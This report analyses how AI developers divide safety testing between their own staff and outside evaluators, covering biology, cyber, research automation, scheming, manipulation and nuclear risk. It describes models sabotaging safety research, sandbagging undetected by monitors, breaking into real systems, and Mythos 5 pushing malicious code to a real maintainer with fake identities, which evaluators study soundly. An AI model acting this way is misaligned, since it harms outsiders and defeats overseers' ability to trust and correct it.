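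Meta has changed the most. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, but Meta worked with eight organisations on Muse Spark, the model in the institute's July 2026 comparison. Scale AI and HandshakeAI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests and attempts to bypass its safeguards. Irregular tested its cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for deception and loss of control. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biosecurity, including threat modelling, designing experiments, and interpreting and validating results. Some of this work supported Meta's own evaluation, so the eight organisations did not each carry out an independent assessment. Unlike OpenAI, Meta had its outside tests finished before it deployed the model widely among its own staff.

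Neither Meta's list nor Google DeepMind's list for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes a government institute, but governments may still have tested those models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI and UK AISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, and the same could be true of tests for other companies.

#### Microsoft and Amazon

Much less evidence exists for Microsoft and Amazon, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade. Both have published safety frameworks that set conditions for stopping a release. According to METR, only Microsoft's also sets conditions for stopping development. Microsoft sorts a model's dangerous capabilities into four levels, from low to critical, and defines the levels in words because it considers them more flexible than numerical limits. At Amazon, the development team applies the safeguards if evaluations show that a model has crossed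 a threshold.

OpenAI used Microsoft's AI Red Team to test GPT-5, so the team clearly has the skill to test frontier models. It examined severe harms, unsafe content and effects on users' mental and social wellbeing. Microsoft was an external evaluator in that case, but it had a financial interest as a major investor in OpenAI. These documents do not show how large the team is or which outsiders, if any, test Microsoft's or Amazon's own models.

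### What the frameworks promise about outsiders

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some provision for accountability, a category that covers both internal and external oversight. The promises to involve outsiders are loose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to do so "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

"As appropriate" lets a developer skip outside testing for any model that it judges doesn't warrant it, without breaking its commitment. OpenAI influences both conditions in its own phrase, though the phrase sounds more specific. Whether an evaluator is available depends partly on how much notice and access OpenAI gives, and whether a test is feasible depends partly on the release date OpenAI chooses. None of the three phrases specifies how many outside evaluators must take part or how much time they must have, or requires the developer to wait for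 their results.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaign with external red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. UK AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, but OpenAI released the model anyway. A capable evaluator was available and wanted to check the fix, but a promise to use outsiders "when available and feasible" does not forbid releasing a model without that check.

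Developers have a reasonable argument for some flexibility. Qualified evaluators are few, and a company that promised outside assessment unconditionally might have to delay a minor update for weeks or hire somebody unsuitable. Even the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess their models, makes exceptions for models that are comparably safe to existing ones and for cases where a reasonable search finds no evaluator. But the code specifies its exceptions, while the developers' own wording allows a company to make whatever exceptions it thinks sensible at the time.

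Anthropic's commitments go somewhat further than its qualifier suggests, since its framework also commits to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute. All the leading developers also do more in practice than these phrases require. OpenAI used nine testers for GPT-5, more than it needed to satisfy "when available and feasible", and Meta went from reporting no work with outsiders on one model to eight partners on a later one. But because this extra testing is voluntary, a company can reduce it without breaking any promise in its framework.

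### Placing the developers

The final table places each company by the strength of its in-house capacity and the breadth of its outside testing. The in-house rating depends on the range and difficulty of the tests that employees run, and on any evidence that their findings affected a release. The outside rating depends on how many organisations took part and how many kinds of risk they covered. It does not include the depth of the outside work, and including it would favour Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be ranked against each other on in-house capacity without headcounts.

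| Developer | In-house capacity | Breadth of outside testing | How certain the placement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong. Several evaluation teams, and alignment tests that led it to shelve a model | Broad. Private and government testers across biology, cybersecurity and alignment | Fairly certain on outside testing; moderately certain on capacity |
| Anthropic | Strong. Wide-ranging alignment tests, and a capability finding that limited a release | Moderate. Few named testers for each model | Moderately certain on both; the newest card may name more partners |
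| Google DeepMind | Probably strong. Demanding tests, but unclear authority over releases | Moderate. Three named testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro across four areas of risk | Uncertain on both; Gemini 4 may have involved other testers |
| Meta | Moderate. A full set of tests for Muse Spark, with outside help on biology | Broad. Eight partners, though some of them advised more than they tested | Uncertain; the evidence comes from a single release |
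| Microsoft | Unclear. It has a red team skilled enough to test another developer's flagship model | Unknown | Very uncertain |
| Amazon | Unclear. It has a framework with thresholds for three kinds of risk | Unknown | Very uncertain |

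## Which risks developers test themselves and which they hand to outsiders

Outsiders test some risks much more than others, and the pattern is similar across companies. The table, based mainly on the Future of Life Institute's comparison, lists the outside testers of four models from the first half of 2026. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

| Risk | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
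|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | None named, though Dyno Therapeutics helped with one test | SecureBio, CAISI | Outside testers | Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, SecureBio |
| Cyberattacks | UK AISI | Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Outside testers | Irregular |
| Automated AI research | None named | None named | Outside testers, on sabotage only | None named |
| Scheming and misalignment | UK AISI | Apollo Research | Outside testers | Apollo Research |
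| Manipulation | None named | No tests reported | Outside testers | No separate tests reported |

The developers also tested almost all of these risks themselves, and none handed a risk over entirely.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In biology, developers usually run the tests, but outsiders supply much of the content. OpenAI's staff tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions that SecureBio had kept unpublished, according to the Future of Life Institute. They also used 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols, which 19 scientists with doctorates had answered for comparison. Another test, TroubleshootingBench, has three questions on each of 52 procedures that experts wrote up from their own work. Even a scientist at the 80th percentile of the comparison group scored only 36.4%.

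OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on original design work, such as identifying proteins that bind to a given target, to see whether it should be rated Critical. The model beat the human baselines on some knowledge tests but stayed below the preset limits on the design tasks, so OpenAI rated it High. SecureBio and CAISI ran their own evaluations.

Anthropic asked nine biologists and two chemists to probe Opus 4.7 and score how much it would help an attacker and how feasible its plans were. They found the model good at combining published research, but weak when a task needed a new approach and overconfident about whether steps in a synthesis would work. Anthropic also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on a two-task test of biological sequence design, and Opus 4.7 did worse than Claude Mythos Preview on both tasks. Anthropic ruled out that the model had crossed the more serious of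 its two thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. It could not be confident either way about the threshold for known weapons, so it applied safeguards in case the model had crossed it.

An uplift trial could reduce that kind of doubt, but these trials are slow and expensive, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported one for these models. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. Anthropic had run two for the earlier Opus 4.6, including one in which scientists with doctorates worked out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Google DeepMind sought laboratory evidence from outside the company because it considered written tests a poor measure of hands-on laboratory skill. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro included early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories.

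OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November followed a similar division. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations behind OpenAI's High and Critical ratings from "additional informational assessments". The new in-house tests that Turner describes include EUREKA-Bench, in which the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on unseen results and grades its novelty separately. In a simulation, the outside firm Sequitur Research had the model plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and a way to check whether the changes had worked.

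SecureBio received a version of the same model without biological safeguards, which OpenAI never released. In SecureBio's tests, this version did better than earlier models in some ways and worse in others, with no clear jump in ability. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch, so OpenAI had an outside estimate of the model's unrestricted biological ability before release.

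### Cyberattacks

In-house and outside tests overlap most in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag exercises, 34 challenges based on publicly known software flaws, and 15 simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. The capture-the-flag exercises had become too easy to be informative. In the hardest test, the model had to find and exploit new flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. It could not produce a complete working attack without help, which the Future of Life Institute gives as OpenAI's reason for rating the model below Critical.

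Three outside bodies, Irregular, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the same model. Irregular used a set of small challenges and a benchmark of longer scenarios. UK AISI used narrow tasks and "cyber ranges" (simulated networks for practising attacks), and allowed up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, for each attempt. The outside tests overlapped with much of OpenAI's own testing, so they are a better check on the company than biology questions supplied by outsiders but run and interpreted by OpenAI's staff.

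UK AISI was the only outside group to test Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's own tests, the model solved 96% of 35 exercises on the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that recent models were close to the maximum score on tests of this type. Anthropic also gave the model 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known flaws, and asked it to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 but far less often than Mythos Preview. UK AISI's test was closer to a real attack. It put the model in a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert more than ten hours to break through, and the model completed about five hours' worth of that work.

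Google DeepMind built its main cyber test, a set of 50 challenges, with an outside partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold, an early warning, but not the capability level that would require extra safeguards. Meta allowed Muse Spark up to 100 guesses at the hidden answer in each exercise and judged the risk moderate.

Outside tests have become outdated about as fast as in-house ones. In April 2025, no model could complete any of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks (Basckeira, *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*). By late 2026 the institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute says the designers modelled the likely threats and reviewed the network's security. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All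 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

These results support OpenAI's ratings. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated Sol High because the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on its own. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating in cybersecurity. UK AISI found a sharp difference between the two models using a test that OpenAI did not design. The test ran with the cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do but not what an ordinary user could get from them.

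### Automated AI research

Outsiders have the smallest part in testing whether a model could automate AI research. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.5 came largely from its own tests, three of which the Future of Life Institute describes. In one, the model contributed to a large internal code repository, and OpenAI graded the results with hidden checks. The other two used 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. OpenAI also used 30 public data-science competitions, which an outsider could repeat. The company concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching its High capability threshold.

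Real bugs suit such a test because an automated researcher would have to fix them, and the model is unlikely to have seen the answers online. But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the 41 bugs are representative, or whether the problems that held up senior staff are harder than the rest of their work.

Anthropic relied even more on information from inside the company. To decide whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold, its staff looked for a sustained doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, using an index adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. They also tested the model on tasks such as speeding up low-level code, training a language model and writing a compiler, but did not use the scores to make the decision. The officer responsible for the safety framework also judged whether the model could replace researchers, based on conversations with employees and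 watching their work, with staff surveys as supporting evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

This approach measures what matters, which is whether the company's research is speeding up, but it gives outsiders no test to rerun. METR had already found fault with one of Anthropic's surveys, and any survey of employees depends on how well they can estimate the time a model saves them.

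Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a public set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a person several hours, but left out two that required internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than its predecessor but stayed below the alert threshold. Meta also used public benchmarks. Outsiders can check results on public benchmarks more easily, although a handful of set tasks may reveal little about a company's actual research. Google DeepMind's outside testers instead examined whether a scheming model doing AI research could sabotage the systems that would succeed it.

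The main exception is METR's later assessment inside Anthropic, which depended on the company's own records.

### Scheming and misalignment

Developers and outsiders both test for scheming, in similar ways but using different evidence. OpenAI's staff examined GPT-5.5 for deception in conversations like those in ChatGPT, and measured how well the model could control what it wrote in its chain of thought. According to the Future of Life Institute, they found the model slightly more misaligned than earlier ones but saw no evidence of severe problems. Apollo Research tested for strategic deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. It found no evidence that the version it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming than the comparison models.

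Anthropic's staff reviewed Opus 4.7's training in-house and reported a bug that had exposed some of the model's chain of thought to supervision. Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview would sabotage research on AI safety. The institute built a simulated working environment and checked that models could not reliably tell records of the simulation from records of real use. It then varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how much freedom the model had and whether the model faced replacement. The institute found that neither model started sabotage on its own, and that both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models. But Mythos Preview continued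 sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6. The institute cautions that the models may have behaved well because they recognised a test.

Some developers use more than one outside evaluator. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic worked with UK AISI and Apollo Research in what the Future of Life Institute calls third-party replications. Anthropic's own staff also examined the model's internal workings for signs that it only appeared aligned. According to the institute, this was the first time a developer had published such work for a frontier model.

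GPT-6 Astra shows why outside testing is useful. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that Astra was the better-aligned model. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, UK AISI found that Astra still sometimes acted outside its task, including by carrying out simulated attacks on outside software, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, but they show that the better-aligned model could still seriously misbehave in cybersecurity work.

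OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, when told to, without its monitors detecting it. A model that did this unprompted would undermine every capability test described above, in-house or external.

### UK AISI's study of an incident in its own tests

The most serious misaligned conduct that an outside evaluator has found occurred in a cybersecurity exercise rather than a test for misalignment. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* records 10 runs in which models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and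 AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

The institute's own mistakes contributed. It had not monitored the models in real time, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions.

The institute then investigated why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation. During a long task, an agent periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly whether the attack would be acceptable.

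With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. It often justified the attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The bad arguments always favoured continuing, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where they acknowledged, when asked, that it would do harm.

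The researchers next tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated.

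Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and that they don't have enough information about the training to explain it firmly.

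Anthropic's separate study of the same records, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified the underlying tendencies as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which earlier system cards had described. In-house staff had therefore already found the weakness when UK AISI discovered how far it would lead a model to go when real people could be affected.

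### Manipulation

Developers differ most on the risk of manipulation. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated conversations and in an experiment with human participants that an ethics committee reviewed. The Future of Life Institute reports that participants' odds of changing a belief were up to 3.6 times as high with the model as with a non-AI comparison. Gemini 3 Pro had produced the same figure, and the company judged both models below its alert threshold. Outside testers looked at radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy.

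Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 for manipulation in-house, using two scenarios: discouraging people from voting and dividing a country politically. It varied how many obstacles the model faced on a simulated social media platform. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in both scenarios but still needed a person to direct most of the work. OpenAI reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, and Meta tested only social engineering (deceiving people to gain access to systems), as part of its cyber work.

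### Why developers divide the work this way

Four plausible explanations each account for part of the split between in-house and external testing: outsiders have rare expertise, governments have secret information, some tests need the developer's own data, and companies want their results to be believed.

A lack of in-house expertise best explains why developers use outside testers in biology. An AI company can hire biologists, but it would struggle to match the range of virologists, chemists and laboratories that it can reach through SecureBio, Dyno Therapeutics or Panoplia. Anthropic's earlier tests also drew on several outside groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic developed its long virology tasks for Sonnet 4.5 with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and Faculty AI contributed tasks in computational biology. Lack of expertise explains less of the outside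 testing in cybersecurity, where developers can already build demanding tests of their own. It hardly explains outside testing for scheming, because Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own alignment researchers, who have far more information about the models than Apollo Research does. And if developers sought outsiders wherever they lacked expertise, one would expect them to bring in political scientists and psychologists to test for manipulation, but Google DeepMind is the only one of the four to report outside tests of it.

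Classified information matters most for nuclear and radiological weapons, where a government can compare a model's answers with intelligence that a company cannot see. It may also help explain why CAISI takes part in testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the published work of government institutes seldom appears to depend on secrets. UK AISI's cyber ranges and sabotage simulations require skill and computing power, and two private organisations, Irregular and SecureBio, test the same kinds of ability. In every field, a test stays informative longer if its answers have never been online, but developers can keep their own questions private too, so this gives them little reason to use outsiders.

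Outsiders do so little testing of automated AI research because it requires internal data. OpenAI's bugs and Anthropic's measurements of its own progress reveal how each company works, and both companies have commercial reasons to protect that information. Investigations of misconduct also require internal data. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts after learning that Claude might have reached the internet during cyber tests, and disclosed three break-ins to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. No outsider could have searched on that scale without the company's cooperation.

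But a developer can remove this obstacle. Anthropic did so for METR, and OpenAI could let an evaluator inspect its 41 bugs without publishing them. So although lack of access is a good explanation of what outsiders have done so far, it is weak evidence that they could do no more. Outside involvement can also improve a developer's own search. Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which its first scan had missed, while gathering transcripts to give to METR.

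Developers' wish for credibility best explains why they have outsiders test their models for scheming. A company learns little by asking Apollo Research to repeat the kind of test its own staff can run, but readers have good reason to doubt a developer's assurance that its product does not deceive people. Evaluators that have made mistakes have the same motive. UK AISI agreed to share the transcripts of its July incident with METR, although it had already published a detailed account of what went wrong.

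Developers seem to seek outside confirmation mainly where it discloses little about them, and a test of a finished model reveals much less about a company than a study of how fast its research is going. If credibility were the main motive everywhere, developers would have invited outsiders to examine automated AI research much earlier, since a company's judgement that it has not crossed its own threshold is just as open to suspicion there. They would also name their testers and let them publish, which Google DeepMind did not do for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

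None of the four explains manipulation well. The most likely reason is that the companies treat it differently in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind has a capability level for harmful manipulation and tests for it both in-house and externally. OpenAI's framework has no such category, and the company reported no in-house or external tests for manipulation for GPT-5.5.

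## Why nuclear and radiological testing depends on governments

A developer can hire virologists or buy test questions from a firm such as SecureBio, but it cannot get nuclear weapons expertise the same way, because US law forbids people who have that expertise from sharing it with anyone the government has not cleared. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

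Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, and the government reads the Act as covering even information that a private citizen works out from public sources. In 1979 the government used this reading to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print a freelance journalist's article on how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist had not seen classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the Act to cover such information.

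The law affects almost every step of an evaluation. A realistic question about weapon design can reveal which problems designers find hard, and the answer key has to contain the correct answers. A model's answer could count as Restricted Data if it were correct, and employees without clearance couldn't tell whether it was. Scores can also reveal information, since a company could gradually work out the correct answer by submitting many versions and getting a score for each. A realistic test therefore needs cleared staff and a secure facility, both of which require government approval.

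A company can still do some of the work alone. It can check whether its model refuses dangerous requests, which requires no knowledge of the right answers. It can also ask unclassified substitute questions, for example about nuclear engineering or the history of weapons programmes. A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that fails such questions is unlikely to be much help to a bomb designer. A high score is much less informative, because a model can know the public literature without being able to find a mistake in a weapon design. Models that beat virologists in their own fields probably no longer fail these easy questions, so developers now learn little from asking them.

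### The difference between nuclear and radiological risk

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from fission, or from fission and fusion together, and cannot be made without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind, the "dirty bomb", uses ordinary explosives. It would contaminate an area and cause panic but would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon. Its design involves few secrets, and its ingredients are easier to find because hospitals and industry use strong radioactive sources. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which describes work on these threats by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials.

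A company can do more of the testing for radiological risk by itself, because much less of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data. The weak points of a particular facility may still be secret for other reasons.

Nuclear risk also involves more than weapon design. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes past success in detecting weapons programmes to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of the large plants involved. It argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. In its simulations, AI quickly improves the technologies that help proliferators, while detection improves in steps, and uncertainty about who is building what grows. The simulations explore possible futures and do not measure any model, but they suggest that a test limited to warhead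 physics would miss part of the danger. A government that already has physicists could benefit more from help with enriching uranium or hiding a plant. Enrichment also falls under the Atomic Energy Act, so the company would still need cleared evaluators for a wider test.

### Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration

The best-documented example of government testing is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes the NNSA as responsible for maintaining the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. The agency can therefore draw on people who know how the weapons work, including those at the department's national laboratories.

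The agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff tried to get information from the model that could help someone misuse nuclear technology, such as to develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. By November the agency had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had launched that model in June, so for much of the pilot the NNSA was testing a model the public could already use, and its findings could lead to better safeguards but could not have delayed the launch.

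Anthropic did not publish the results, citing the sensitivity of the work. It told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public does not know how many questions the NNSA asked, how it judged the answers, or whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic publishes scores and describes where its models fail.

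After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. The team probably did not always know which fact about weapon design made something a warning sign, but it could still use the list to look for that sign.

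The two organisations share interests beyond testing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a way to learn how to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which would make the government a user of the model as well as its tester. When Anthropic later announced plans for broader scientific collaboration, it listed the nuclear work among its past projects with the Energy Department.

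### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations, much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used synthetic data. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate a test set of concerning and benign prompts, which numbered more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

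In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. A set of a little over 300 would then have contained only about 80 benign prompts. Even if those 80 were typical of harmless conversations, flagging none of them would be statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%, and synthetic prompts may not be typical.

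Small error rates matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 but flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong, and a person or another system would have to sort them.

Anthropic saw a version of this problem when it ran the classifier on some real traffic. While the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well outside the test, but its account gives no error rates for real conversations.

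All these numbers measure how well a safeguard, the classifier, recognises a dangerous subject. They don't measure how much Claude could help a person who got past it. Anthropic could publish them because the prompts and labels were not classified, whereas measuring the model's ability would have depended on the NNSA's knowledge of which answers were right.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects anyone. In remarks that the institute summarises, she describes Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb as security theatre. She argues that a model's abilities depend on its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none for the classifier to block.

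Her argument is strongest for precise design details that have never left the weapons laboratories. It is weaker for knowledge that a model can assemble from scattered public sources, or work out by reasoning, as the journalist at *The Progressive* tried to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identified the use of public sources as a key risk, because the model could find obscure information in them and put it in a form that non-experts could understand. Only someone who knows the secrets can judge how close a model's reasoning comes to them. The NNSA has presumably formed a view on this, and its unpublished findings would do more to settle the disagreement than any information about the classifier.

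### Other developers

OpenAI has considered these risks since at least 2023, when it had red-teamers test whether GPT-4 could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They found that the model could describe common ways to obtain such weapons, including past attempts that had succeeded. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 could shorten the research, but that access to it was not enough for proliferation, which requires more than information.

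OpenAI's later tests used substitute questions. In the system card for deep research, an agent launched in February 2025, OpenAI said it had assessed nuclear and radiological risks using only unclassified information, and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Department of Energy. Two months later, OpenAI revised its safety framework and moved these risks into its "research categories", which also include sandbagging. The framework therefore sets no nuclear threshold that would oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or delay a release.

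Google DeepMind's framework has grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and so have the outside tests of its Gemini models. The named testers are private organisations, and there is no sign that a weapons laboratory took part. Private firms can employ cleared staff, but these nuclear tests probably relied on unclassified material. Grouping the weapons also makes results harder to interpret, because a company can correctly report that a model is below its threshold for all four even if it tested the model thoroughly for biological weapons and hardly at all for nuclear ones.

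Neither Meta nor xAI has described anything comparable to Anthropic's work with the NNSA. The first version of Meta's framework, from 2025, covered chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and the outside work reported for Muse Spark did not include nuclear weapons either. The public benchmarks that a framework like xAI's can draw on cannot contain Restricted Data, so they can at best provide substitute questions.

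Some work may not be public. The Frontier Model Forum's workstream brings its member companies together with nuclear security experts to agree on threat models, evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier with the Forum so that other developers could copy it. They could do so without repeating a year of red-teaming, but they would learn nothing about their own models' abilities from it.

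### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's own policies

Anthropic now gives nuclear weapons a smaller place in its main safety framework. The 2025 version set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the 2026 rewrite commits Anthropic to maintain certain protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, follows the newer scheme. In it, Anthropic summarises its findings under four threat models, two for chemical and biological weapons and two for autonomous AI. None is specific to nuclear weapons, although the card includes weapons development among the fields in which automated research could be dangerous.

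Anthropic still covers radiological and nuclear threats in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law. But a reader cannot tell from the system card's summary whether anyone tested the model for them. Anthropic may have a good reason for the change, such as a judgement that obtaining fissile material remains the main obstacle whatever information a model can provide. If that judgement rests on the NNSA's findings, Anthropic may be unable to publish the evidence for it.

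### Government testing beyond the NNSA

Broader government programmes do not obviously fill the gap. CAISI concentrates on other risks. The tests that the Trump administration finalised in August 2026, after a June order, measure hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A developer could cooperate fully with both and still have no official assessment of nuclear risk.

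Britain designs its own warheads at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, so it has the expertise for a programme like the NNSA's. UK AISI's published tests of recent Claude and GPT models concern cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour. But the institute does not publish everything it finds and would have an obvious reason to withhold nuclear results, so the lack of published nuclear results is weak evidence that no such tests took place.

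### When the government is the only examiner

In most outside testing, the developer knows more than the evaluator, but with nuclear weapons the evaluator knows more. The company may block engineers and students for no good reason if the NNSA overestimates a model's danger, or release the model with weak safeguards if the agency underestimates it. Anthropic can notice when a harmless conversation sets off its classifier, as it did with conversations about news from the Middle East, but it has no comparable way to notice if the list of indicators is missing something important.

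Outside readers have even less information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans should not accept high-stakes AI systems purely on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. With nuclear testing, outside readers currently have to take on faith that the NNSA is competent and that the developer is willing to act on what the agency tells it.

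The arrangement also depends on relations between the company and the government. Axios reported in late 2024 that partnerships like the pilot might not survive the change of president. The pilot did continue, and it produced the classifier in August 2025. On 27 February 2026, however, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk.

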